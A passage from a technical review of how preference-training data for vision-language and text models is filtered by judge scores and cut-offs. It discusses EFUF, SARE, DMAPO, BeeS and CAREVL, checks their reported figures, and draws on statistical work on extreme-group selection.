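Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on visual faithfulness directly in *Journey Before Destination*. They studied reasoning chains, the step-by-step text that some models write before a final answer. Some steps, which they call perception steps, describe the image ("Solution A has 5 particles"), while others draw conclusions from those descriptions. Only perception steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image.

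ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote a reasoning chain for each of 300 questions, 100 each from three collections of science, math and general academic problems. Two of the study's researchers then counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in every chain. The chains averaged 5.7 steps. One rater counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per chain and the other 3.4, and both counted an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps. Four judge models did the same task.

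| Judge | Agreement on perception steps | Agreement on unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

These figures are intraclass correlations, not percentages of matching labels. A value of 1 means the judge's counts and the human counts rise and fall together perfectly from chain to chain, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Uppaal and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. The better judges identified which steps described the image almost as well as people did, but they were much less reliable at identifying whether the description was right.

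Even a correlation of 0.69 may overstate how useful the judge's scores are for setting a cut-off. The standard version of this measure ignores a constant difference between raters. If people count 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in four chains and a judge counts 1, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, but a rule that accepts only error-free chains would accept two by the human counts and none by the judge's. The comparison also used only totals, so a judge could match the human count while flagging a different step. Uppaal and colleagues don't report how well the two people agreed, so it's unclear how much room for improvement remains.

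Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement on unfaithful steps also differed by subject, at 0.56 on the science questions and 0.73 on the math questions. Asking it to describe the image before judging raised overall agreement from 0.66 to 0.69, but also asking it to justify each label lowered agreement to 0.65. This result gives some reason to doubt that requiring GPT-4V to explain every VLFeedback rating made its ratings more accurate.

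Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. In a separate test, Uppaal and colleagues treated Claude 4 Sonnet's labels as correct and measured how well other models detected unfaithful steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses unfaithful steps or flags faithful ones. ThinkLite-VL, asked to check its own steps, scored only 30.8. F1 and intraclass correlation aren't directly comparable, but the two Claude models seem to agree with each other far more than either agrees with people, so they may share many of the same mistakes.

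### One grade for many claims

A single grade for a whole answer doesn't record which part is wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the question asked for the main objects in a picture of a barn. One model wrote a long description of two cows, the stall, the hay and the cows' ear tags. GPT-4V gave it a 3, because the cows and the barn were right but the answer wrongly called the picture black and white and added speculative details. Another model's one-sentence answer named a cow and a calf in a barn. GPT-4V detected no calf and gave the answer a 1.

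The human raters all disagreed with GPT-4V's preference for the long answer. They thought it was badly written and that the ear tags were also made up. With cut-offs at 5 and 1, the short answer becomes a negative example and the long one, which has more errors, is left out. An error seems to lower the score less when more correct text surrounds it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favor long but inaccurate answers.

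According to Uppaal and colleagues, *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into small factual claims and uses a trained model to test whether the image supports each one. The description of the grey cat asleep on a blue sofa beside an open laptop contains about eight claims: there is a cat, it is grey, it is asleep, there is a sofa, the sofa is blue, the cat is on it, a laptop is beside it and the laptop is open. The laptop is really closed, so seven of the eight claims are true and the share of supported claims is 88%.

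A judge that scores the whole answer could reasonably give this description a 3, and the cut-offs would then discard all eight claims. Checking each claim separately would let a developer keep all eight, with seven labelled true and one labelled false.

Combining the claims back into one score, though, brings back some of the old problem. Adding eight more true claims about the room would raise the share of true claims from 88% to 94% without correcting the error about the laptop. The checker's mistakes also add up. If it judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right only 66% of the time.

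### Cut-offs tested on labelled objects

Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked the cut-offs in *EFUF* (Efficient Fine-Grained Unlearning Framework) against human labels before training with those cut-offs. Unlearning here means training a model to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the image.

They collected 200 image descriptions written by two vision-language models, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, and labelled every object in them by hand as real or hallucinated. They then used CLIP to score how well each object matched its image. Because most objects fill only part of a picture, they slid a window across the image and kept the best match:

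$$S(o)=\max_{w\in W}\text{CLIP}(o,w).$$

Here $o$ is the object's name, and $W$ is the set of image regions the window covers. Real objects scored higher on average, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Xing and colleagues chose cut-offs of 32 for positives and 23 for negatives.

| | MiniGPT4 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of real objects | 28.26 | 28.64 |
| Average score of hallucinated objects | 25.35 | 26.11 |
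| Hallucinated, among objects above 32 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Real, among objects below 23 | 2.3% | 1.7% |

These error rates are very low, but they would probably be somewhat higher on new descriptions, because Xing and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same objects on which they measured the errors. They also used the same cut-offs for two other models, mPLUG-Owl and ShareGPT4V, whose objects they had not labelled in this test.

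The method also checks only whether an object is present. In the cat description, "laptop" could get a high score because the image contains a laptop, and the phrase calling it open would then become a positive example. Xing and colleagues leave wrong attributes and positions to future work.

### The objects between 23 and 32

The error rates cover only the two ends of the scale. Xing and colleagues don't report how many objects scored between 23 and 32, or how many of those were hallucinated. This middle range probably contains many objects, since the average scores for real and hallucinated objects both fall inside it.

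Assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve allows a rough estimate, but it makes the published error rates hard to believe as stated. If just one of MiniGPT4's objects scoring above 32 was hallucinated, at least 154 must have scored that high for the error rate to round to 0.6%. To match both the averages and the error rates, the scores would have to be so tightly bunched that only about 2% of objects passed 32, which would require nearly 7,000 objects in at most 200 descriptions.

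The published figures fit much better if the percentages were calculated the other way around, so that 0.6% of MiniGPT4's *hallucinated* objects scored above 32 and 2.3% of its *real* objects scored below 23. On that reading, bell curves with a standard deviation of 2.7 give 0.7% and 2.6% for MiniGPT4, and 1.5% and 1.8% for LLaVA, all close to the published figures.

The difference matters because most objects in a description are real. Let $h$ be the share of all objects that are hallucinated, $a$ the share of real objects that score below 23, and $b$ the share of hallucinated objects that do. The share of negative labels that are wrong is then

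$$\frac{(1-h)\,a}{(1-h)\,a+h\,b}.$$

In a separate human check, Xing and colleagues found that 27.3% of the objects MiniGPT4 mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 14.7% for LLaVA. From the bell curves, $b$ is about 19% for MiniGPT4 and 12.5% for LLaVA. With the published $a$ values of 2.3% and 1.7%, about 24% of MiniGPT4's negative labels and 44% of LLaVA's would be wrong. Only 2% to 3% of either model's positive labels would be wrong. About 87% of all objects would fall in the middle band.

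These estimates rely on rounded figures and an assumed curve, so the true values could be quite different. But when hallucinations are rare, a large share of any judge's negatives can be wrong even if it wrongly fails only a small share of the true statements, because there are so many more of them.

### EFUF's three losses

To build the training data, Xing and colleagues had each model describe photographs from MSCOCO, a public image dataset, and used a text model to pick out the objects mentioned. They labelled stretches of text between punctuation marks instead of whole answers. In one of their examples, a model describes an airplane in flight and adds that its landing gear is down, though no landing gear is visible. If "landing gear" scores below 23, the clause that mentions it becomes a negative example. The model receives the image, the prompt and the text before that clause, and the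 text after it is not used in training.

A clause can contain both a real object and a hallucinated one. If "airplane" scored above 32 and "landing gear" below 23, the rule would put the same clause in both the positive and negative sets.

The training uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability:

$$L_{\text{ft}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid v,x,y_{<i}).$$

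Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text $y$, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Xing and colleagues combine three versions of this loss:

$$L=L_{\text{pos}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{neg}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{sent}}.$$

The positive loss $L_{\text{pos}}$ is $L_{\text{ft}}$ on clauses with high-scoring objects, so minimizing it makes those clauses more likely. The negative loss $L_{\text{neg}}$ is $-L_{\text{ft}}$ on clauses with low-scoring objects, so minimizing it makes those clauses less likely. Used alone, the negative loss can ruin a model's ability to write coherent text. The sentence loss $L_{\text{sent}}$ is $L_{\text{ft}}$ on complete answers and is meant to preserve that ability. The weights are $\lambda_1=0.3$ and $\lambda_2=0.2$.

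An answer qualifies for the sentence loss if its objects' scores average more than 27.5. Xing and colleagues chose this third cut-off to get about as many complete answers as clauses, not to separate good answers from bad ones. An answer whose four objects score 31, 30, 29 and 22 averages 28, so it qualifies. The object that scored 22 is probably hallucinated, so the negative loss would lower the probability of its clause while the sentence loss raised the probability of the same words.

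The method doesn't need preference pairs or a reference model, and it updates only the layers that connect the image to the language model. Training MiniGPT4 took about 3 GPU hours, compared with the 8 to 16 GPU hours that Xing and colleagues cite for earlier work with DPO.

### What each loss contributed

Xing and colleagues measured hallucination mainly with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a description with MSCOCO's list of objects in the image. The sentence-level version gives the share of answers that mention at least one object not in the image. People also checked 100 answers from each model. The table shows MiniGPT4's results with different parts of the method. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values mean more fluent writing.

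| Training | CHAIR, sentence level (%) | Answers with a hallucination, human check (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 69 | 0.134 |
| Positive and negative whole answers | 42.4 | 56 | 0.120 |
| Positive and negative clauses | 36.1 | 39 | 0.170 |
| Sentence loss only | 44.1 | 58 | 0.120 |
| All three losses | 38.9 | 45 | 0.121 |

Training on clauses reduced hallucination much more than training on whole answers. This supports labelling smaller pieces of text, although the two versions also differed in fluency. Without the sentence loss, broken and incoherent sentences made the text largely unreadable. Adding it restored fluency but raised the CHAIR hallucination score from 36.1 to 38.9, undoing some of the improvement.

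The version with unreadable text scored higher than the original on two automatic measures of quality. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human-written captions, rose from 43.8 before training to 47.3 after. GPT-4's rating of how much of the image a description covered rose slightly, from 86.7 to 87.2.

The whole-answer and clause versions of unlearning both used positive examples as well as negative ones, so they don't show what the negatives could achieve alone.

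The full method also lowered CHAIR for the other three models, from 52.8 to 41.9 for LLaVA, from 71.1 to 40.5 for mPLUG-Owl and from 46.8 to 36.9 for ShareGPT4V. POVID, a version of LLaVA trained with DPO, did about as well on CHAIR (41.3), but people found hallucinations in 29% of its answers, compared with 24% for EFUF. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

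Xing and colleagues also varied the weight on the negative loss, using ShareGPT4V and a separate set of validation images.

| Weight $\lambda_1$ | CHAIR, sentence level (%) | Answers with a hallucination, human check (%) | GPT-4 coverage rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.3 | 30 | 89.5 | 0.155 |
| 0.2 | 38.5 | 20 | 91.2 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 36.9 | 18 | 90.9 | 0.154 |
| 0.4 | 21.0 | 13 | 88.5 | 0.243 |

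A weight of 0.1 had almost no effect. At 0.4, CHAIR fell sharply, but the model was losing its ability to write long, informative sentences. Part of the drop may come from the model writing less, because an answer that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to include a wrong one. In the human check, the share of *objects* that were hallucinated was slightly higher at 0.4 (5.9%) than at 0.3 (5.2%).

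Raising $\lambda_2$, the weight on the sentence loss, from 0.1 to 0.3 had roughly the opposite effect. It improved perplexity from 0.187 to 0.152 but increased CHAIR from 35.7 to 39.4. Some of the increase in CHAIR could come from hallucinated objects in the complete answers that passed the third cut-off.

### A follow-up with the same cut-offs

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, kept EFUF's CLIP scores, its three losses and all three cut-offs, but didn't label new objects to check the cut-offs. They wanted to know whether the improvement lasts when a model is trained further.

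They took models trained with EFUF and briefly retrained them on some of the original hallucinated text. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 140 examples were enough to bring CHAIR almost back to its starting level. Their own method, called SARE, changes how training uses the negative loss. At each step, it first finds a small shift $\epsilon^*$ in the model's parameters that would make the hallucinated text more likely again:

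$$\epsilon^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{neg}}(\theta)\rVert}.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{neg}}$ is the direction in which the negative loss rises fastest, and $\rho$, set to 0.05, is the size of the shift. SARE then computes the update that reduces the negative loss at the shifted position and applies it to the original parameters. This is meant to keep hallucinated text unlikely even if later training moves the parameters slightly. The other two losses work as before, and each training step takes only about 7% longer.

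| Model | Method | CHAIR before training | CHAIR after training | CHAIR after 140 retraining examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 |

SARE reduced hallucination more and kept more of the improvement after retraining, although mPLUG-Owl still lost part of it. EFUF did better in the human checks than on CHAIR. People found hallucinations in 42% of LLaVA's answers before training, 24% after EFUF and 29% after the retraining, so by this measure EFUF kept most of its benefit. CHAIR recognizes only a fixed list of object types, which may explain some of the difference.

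Fang and colleagues also tested the losses separately, and their results on LLaVA differ from the earlier ones on MiniGPT4. On MiniGPT4, the clauses produced most of the reduction in CHAIR and the sentence loss very little. On LLaVA, training on positive and negative clauses without the sentence loss lowered CHAIR only from 49.4 to 46.1. The sentence loss alone lowered it to 37.8, but the model also became much worse at answering yes-or-no questions about which objects were present.

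The best weight on the negative loss was also hard to predict. With SARE on LLaVA, CHAIR was 49.0 at a weight of 0.1, 30.2 at 0.2, 29.1 at 0.3 and 50.4 at 0.4. The highest weight removed the benefit, whereas with EFUF on ShareGPT4V the highest weight had produced the lowest CHAIR score but damaged the writing. A developer who reuses EFUF's cut-offs on a new model still has to tune the loss weights for that model.

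## What is lost when middle-scoring responses are thrown away?

The main argument for dropping middle scores is that labels are least certain near a cut-off. Suppose a judge uses a ten-point scale, and its scores differ from an answer's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one cut-off at 5.5, an answer whose true quality is 6 gets the wrong label 31% of the time, while an answer whose true quality is 9 almost never does. If scores between 4 and 7 are dropped instead, the answer with a true quality of 6 is dropped 82% of the time, labelled positive 16% and labelled negative 2%.

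Removing uncertain labels also removes the data that goes with them. EFUF's cut-offs of 23 and 32 probably left out about 87% of the objects. A text-only method called DMAPO drops even more, and its developers measured how the result changes with the share of data kept.

### DMAPO keeps 3.45% of its answers

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model they wanted to train, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, write four answers to each of 13,559 questions. Three copies of Qwen3-8B then scored all 54,236 answers from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy, the "process critic", looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 points from all three scores.

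An answer became a positive example if all three adjusted scores were at least 7, and a negative example if all three were at most 4. The scores also had to be close together, with a variance below 2.5. This left 951 positives and 920 negatives, together 3.45% of the answers.

Yao and colleagues used KTO to train the model on these answers and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10. They also repeated the training with larger and smaller shares of the answers.

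| Training data | Answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 7.41 |
| 100% | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| About 20% | 10,847 | 7.15 |
| About 10% | 5,424 | 7.20 |
| About 5% | 2,712 | 7.25 |
| 3.45% (the cut-offs above) | 1,871 | 7.50 |
| About 1% | 542 | 7.18 |
| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 |

Only one of the six shares of answers kept for training produced a model that beat the untrained one. Between 100% and 5%, dropping more answers made training less harmful but still not useful.

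The random control gives the best evidence that the choice of answers matters. With the same number of examples and the same training recipe, the random set scored 0.40 points lower than the filtered set. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model has followed precise instructions, the filtered set reached 57.3%, compared with 52.8% for the random set and 52.7% for the untrained model.

The drop at 1% is harder to interpret because that set is both smaller and more extreme. Training on 542 random answers would have helped separate the two effects, but Yao and colleagues did not do this.

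On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same procedure kept 3.41% of the answers. The model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench after training, compared with 7.85 before. The other six training methods Yao and colleagues tried on Llama scored slightly lower, from 7.55 to 7.75.

GPT-4o also compared answers directly on 200 prompts from a different source. It chose the DMAPO model's answer 50.5% of the time and the answer of a model trained with SimPO, another preference method, 26.5% of the time. These comparisons didn't include the untrained model or the random control, so they don't show what the filter itself added.

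### A peak that the published rule doesn't explain

Going from 5% to 3.45% raised the MT-Bench score by 0.25, more than the improvement from 100% to 5%. The details of the filter make this jump look doubtful.

The variance requirement should rarely exclude an answer. If three whole-number scores all lie between 7 and 10, their variance exceeds 2.5 only when two are at one end of that range and the third is at the other, as with 7, 7 and 10. The same goes for scores between 1 and 4. Yet Yao and colleagues report that removing the requirement increased the kept set from 1,871 answers to about 4,297. To explain that increase, more than half of the answers that passed the cut-offs would need this pattern, although the median variance across all answers was zero.

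The results for the critic have a similar problem. It removed only 172 answers, about 8% of the set, but Yao and colleagues credit it with raising the MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 7.50. When they capped its deductions at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the scores were 7.37, 7.46, 7.50 and 7.48. If the evaluators gave whole-number scores, as in all three published examples, all four caps would keep exactly the same answers, because any deduction takes a 7 below the cut-off and none is large enough to do that to an 8. The differences between the four scores would then be noise, and the largest, 0.13, is more than the 0.09 by which DMAPO beat the untrained model.

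The scores may have been fractional, or the published rule may differ from the one in the code. Either way, the exact location of the peak is weak evidence for choosing cut-offs. The gap between filtered and random answers is larger and appears on more than one test.

### Fewer examples, pairs and questions

The best-measured loss is of pairs, each made up of a positive and a negative answer to the same question. Only 614 questions had both, and they gave 742 pairs. Training on those pairs with DPO gave an MT-Bench score of 7.35, and two other pairwise methods gave 7.32 and 7.38. KTO, which could use all 1,871 answers, was the only method to beat the untrained model.

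If the labels had been independent of the questions, there would have been only about 48 pairs. The kept answers evidently cluster in questions that Mistral answers either very well or very badly, which produces more pairs but covers fewer questions. The 614 questions that yielded pairs account for at least 1,228 of the kept answers, and the remaining 643 answers could come from at most 643 other questions. The set therefore covers at most 1,257 questions, and at least 91% of the questions contributed nothing. The same number of answers chosen at random, 1,871, would cover about 1,780 questions.

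The range of topics narrowed much less. When Yao and colleagues sorted all the answers into 200 groups by meaning, the filtered set included answers from 184 groups and the random set from 187. The wording in the filtered set was slightly more repetitive.

Filtering also didn't save computing time. The whole procedure took 13.8 GPU hours, while KTO on 20,000 ready-made examples took 3.8 hours. Training took only 0.6 of the 13.8 hours. Generating and scoring answers took the rest, and most of that work went into answers that the filter discarded.

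### Uneven losses across question types

DMAPO's score on the maths questions in MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70, although its average rose. Its coding score improved by almost as much, from 5.60 to 6.30. Each category has only ten questions, so a few bad answers can change its score substantially.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have marked down long derivations, and that maths questions, already scarce, may have become scarcer after filtering. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many maths answers the filter kept. Maths scores also fell for all seven of the other methods they trained on Mistral, including DPO, whose score fell to 4.70. With KTO on 20,000 unfiltered examples, the score fell to 6.00, a smaller drop than DMAPO's. Any link between the measured fall in maths and the missing middle scores is therefore only a guess.

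The same could happen with images. A judge may give 5s and 1s when the question is whether a picture contains a dog, but mostly 3s when the question is about a trend in a crowded chart. Keeping only the 5s and 1s would then leave plenty of training data about dogs and very little about charts, where the model may need more help.

### Almost-right answers disappear

Keeping only the VLFeedback responses scored 5 or 1 removes every 3, the grade for broadly right answers that may have subtle errors. The description of the cat that wrongly says the laptop is open is useful because it differs from a correct description in only one detail. A model trained only on accurate descriptions and descriptions of the wrong animal could learn to tell the two apart without checking whether laptops are open.

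In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a model asked about the benefits of intermittent fasting promised that it would cure diabetes, prevent cancer and raise IQ by 20 points. The filter discarded this dangerous answer because it scored 6 for helpfulness, 3 for factuality and 7 for conciseness. A vague and childish account of photosynthesis ("Plants eat sunlight") scored 3, 2 and 4 on the same measures and became a negative. Requiring low scores on every measure favors negatives that are bad in every way, but a typical hallucination is fluent, helpful in tone and false.

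No experiment on VLFeedback has measured this loss by adding the responses that scored 3 back as negatives. The nearest evidence comes from studies, discussed below, that compared mild and extreme negatives.

### Labels that track length or authorship

A judge's scores can correlate with features unrelated to faithfulness, such as length, and keeping only the highest and lowest scores strengthens these correlations. For example, if length and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.30 across all answers, their correlation would be about 0.55 among answers in the top and bottom 5% of scores. The score's correlation with true faithfulness would also rise, but the difference in length could be easier for the model to learn.

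Authorship is a particular concern in VLFeedback because GPT-4V wrote many of the 5s and weak models must have written many of the 1s. DMAPO avoids this problem because the model being trained writes every answer.

The evidence on length is limited. The answers DMAPO kept had a median length of 201, compared with 213 in the random set and 219 in the full pool. Yao and colleagues don't give separate lengths for positives and negatives, and a model could exploit a difference between the two. After training, the model's answers averaged 262 tokens, up from 247, so it didn't simply learn to be brief.

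### Confident mistakes survive

Discarding middle-scoring responses removes many random errors, but it keeps any answer that the judge misreads badly, such as the two VLFeedback answers about the clock on the wall. These mistakes then make up a larger share of the wrong labels that remain.

Using several evaluators helps only if they check the same thing and fail in different ways. DMAPO's three evaluators were copies of one model that separately scored helpfulness, factuality and concision. Only one checked facts, with some help from the critic. Three high scores are therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than three separate fact-checks would be.

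When Yao and colleagues switched the evaluator to Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini, the kept set overlapped with the original by only 71% and 75%, respectively, yet MT-Bench scores stayed at 7.45 and 7.46. The result didn't depend on one evaluator's particular choices. But different models can make the same mistake, and no human checked the labels, so the share of confident errors is unknown.

### What statisticians say about extreme groups

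Psychologists have long faced a similar choice when they turn test scores into "high" and "low" groups. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) calculated that splitting a bell-shaped measure at its median multiplies its correlation with any other measure by 0.798. For a standard test of whether two measures are related, that is like throwing away 36% of the sample. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle, and by their formula a cut at the 90th percentile is like losing about 66% of the sample.

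They think such a split can be defended only if the discarded detail is mostly error or if discarding it brings a benefit that makes up for the loss. They also warn against trusting a single favorable result. In simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30, splitting at the median raised the measured correlation 24% of the time by chance.

*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) allows scores to be split when they are highly skewed or when the relationship isn't a straight line. MacCallum and colleagues reject both exceptions and recommend transforming the scores or fitting a curve.

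Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) examined a separate practice, dropping the middle before splitting, in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*. It began as a way to save money. If a researcher has cheap test scores for many people but can afford to interview only 100, choosing people with very high and very low scores makes a relationship easier to detect than choosing at random. But Preacher and colleagues stress that this advantage disappears if the researcher has already collected all the data and then discards the middle. This is the case with VLFeedback, where GPT-4V has already scored every answer.

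If the scores must become two labels anyway, though, dropping some of the middle does help. Preacher and colleagues cite a 1961 result by the statistician Leonard Feldt, who found that comparing two groups works best when each contains the most extreme 25% to 27% of the scores. The reason is that people near the middle add noise to both groups while barely adding to the difference between them. For a weak, straight-line relationship and bell-shaped scores, the share of the original information that survives is

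$$\frac{2h^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of the sample in each group and $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off.

| Share of the sample kept | Information kept after turning scores into two labels |
|---|---|
| 100% (split at the median) | 64% |
| 54% | 81% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 3.45% | 21% |

By this calculation, the best middle band to discard contains a little under half of the data. Keeping 20% is about as good as keeping everything, but keeping less than that loses information quickly.

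DMAPO's results follow a different pattern and continued to improve as the share of responses kept fell from 100% to 3.45%. A statistician comparing two groups is estimating one average difference, and putting a few people in the wrong group only shrinks that estimate. Preference training changes what a model writes, so a wrong label can teach it something false. That would make doubtful labels more harmful in training than in a survey and justify discarding a wider middle band. The table is therefore a poor guide to the best share to keep, but it does show that discarding responses loses information even when every remaining label is right.

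Discarding the middle scores makes differences look larger than they are across all answers. DMAPO's positives averaged 9.23 and its negatives 2.42, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter created that gap. A test set built with the same filter will also make a trained model look better than it would on ordinary answers.

Second, looking only at the ends of a scale hides what happens between them. A researcher can mistake a curved relationship for a straight line, and a developer who trains and tests only on 5s and 1s can't tell whether the model handles small errors.

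Preacher and colleagues also dispute that middle scores are less reliable. In an illustrative 15-question test, reliability was 0.42 for the middle half of people and 0.35 for each outer quarter. Most tests have many questions of medium difficulty, so they separate average people best. It isn't clear that a model grading images behaves like a personality test. But even if a judge measures a middling answer as precisely as any other, the label can still be doubtful because the score lies close to a cut-off. Training on the score itself would avoid that problem.

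### Choosing pairs by the gap between scores

A developer can also keep middle-scoring answers and discard only the pairs whose scores are close. For the cat photograph, a minimum gap of 3 would keep two pairs, 5 over 1 and 4 over 1. The vague but correct description, which cut-offs at 5 and 1 would drop, would become the positive in the second pair. Lowering the minimum to 2 would also bring in the open-laptop description, as a negative against the best answer and a positive against the dog description.

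Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue that large score gaps between answers protect against noisy labels. A judge's error of −1 reverses the order of two answers if their true gap is 0.5, but not if it is 4. They also show that such noise makes a model learn weaker preferences than it should, and that choosing pairs with large gaps has the opposite effect.

They tested this on text by training Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. A separate reward model measured the gaps. GPT-4 then judged the trained models against an older OpenAI model.

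| Pairs used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Largest gaps | 91.2% |
| Random | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 81.0% |
| Gaps near zero | 73.3% |
| Most negative gaps | 25.8% |

A negative gap means the reward model gave a higher score to the answer the dataset marked as worse. Pairs with gaps near zero did worse than random ones, which supports dropping doubtful comparisons. But pairs with negative gaps did far more damage, so much of the benefit of filtering may come from removing clearly reversed labels.

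A single source of scores wasn't dependable. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, choosing the largest gaps by the same reward model gave 82.3%, slightly below random pairs at 84.3% and well below the full dataset at 92.0%. Deng and colleagues therefore combine two sources. The second is a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs, whose log-ratios serve as scores. Their method, BeeS, turns each gap into a probability that the pair is in the right order and combines them as

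$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both sources give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, and the pair will probably be discarded.

Llama-3-8B trained on the 6,000 pairs that BeeS ranked highest, about 10% of UltraFeedback, had a win rate of 19.5% against GPT-4 after a correction for answer length. Training on the full dataset gave 17.3%, and training on 6,000 random pairs gave 12.3%. Unlike most of DMAPO's settings, the random subset still improved on the starting model, which scored 9.6%.

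### Bad negatives instead of the worst ones

A preference pair can have a large score gap without using the lowest-scoring response as the negative. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had text models write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked answers at seven points in the score range: the highest, the lowest, the average, and one and two standard deviations above and below the average. They then made a dataset from each possible pair of points, 21 in all, and used these to train four models with DPO.

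The best results usually came from pairing a positive answer scoring two standard deviations above the average with a negative answer scoring two below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the average gave 34.6%, so a small gap between scores lowered the win rate much more than using the worst answer as the negative.

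Training on best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may have an obvious flaw, so the model can tell it from the best without learning much about quality. DMAPO also had a low final training loss, 0.037 compared with 0.441 for KTO on unfiltered data, and Yao and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model will do well on new questions.

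These results don't support using average answers as negatives. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of answers are more than two standard deviations below the average. Xiao and colleagues' final method, however, uses the worst of five random answers as the negative, which on average is only about 1.2 standard deviations below. When the positive was the best of 400 answers, this method had a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the negative was also chosen from all 400.

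VLFeedback has four answers per question, so the worst of the four is usually a fairly mild negative. A fixed cut-off at 1 instead collects the worst answers in the whole dataset, so it is more likely to pick out the obviously broken answers that Xiao and colleagues found less useful.

### Giving uncertain examples a second use

In *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept their uncertain examples and used them in a different stage of training. They were training a vision-language model as a judge that picks the better of two answers about an image and explains why. Their questions came from several datasets, including VLFeedback.

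GPT-4o first chose the better answer in each pair. Five text-only reward models, given a caption instead of the image, then judged the same pair. If at least four of them agreed with GPT-4o, the pair counted as high-confidence, and the new judge learned to imitate GPT-4o's verdict and explanation. About 60,000 pairs met this threshold.

For the other 15,000, the reward models' choice replaced GPT-4o's verdict if at least four of them had voted against it. Otherwise, GPT-4o's verdict stood. The partly trained judge then wrote ten verdicts with explanations for each pair, and another model scored them for relevance, accuracy, logic and clarity. The highest-scoring explanation that reached the right verdict became the positive example for DPO. All the others became negatives, including those that reached the right verdict with weaker reasoning.

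The table shows how often each version of the judge, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, chose the better answer on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of image-related answers.

| Training | Overall (%) | Hallucination questions (%) | Reasoning questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering by reward models | 49.8 | 46.5 | 55.3 |
| High-confidence examples only | 54.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| Uncertain examples added, random wrong verdicts as negatives | 54.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
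| Uncertain examples added, all weaker verdicts as negatives | 67.8 | 66.3 | 56.3 |

Filtering improved results by 4.5 points, and bringing back the uncertain examples with random negatives added only 0.6. The big improvement came from using every weaker explanation as a negative. Dai and colleagues didn't apply this step to the high-confidence examples, so the step might have worked just as well without uncertain data. The experiment shows that uncertain examples can be useful after relabelling, but not that they are better than more of the certain ones.

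Dai and colleagues' tests of different negatives agree with Xiao and colleagues' results. Using only the lowest-scoring wrong verdict as the negative hardly changed the judge's accuracy, while using the highest-scoring one improved it. Dai and colleagues think explanations with subtle errors teach the judge more. This is the closest evidence on images that discarding almost-right examples makes training less effective, though it concerns a judge's explanations, not descriptions of a picture.

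Reasoning scores barely changed in any version. Dai and colleagues suspect that their filter kept few reasoning examples, because a short caption often lacks the details needed to check an argument. They don't report how many it kept, so this is another plausible but unmeasured case of a filter removing one type of question more than others.

Their training data also contained no ties, so the judge had no examples of two equally good answers to learn from. They blame this for its weaker results on pairs that people rated as equal.

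### Partial credit without a cut-off

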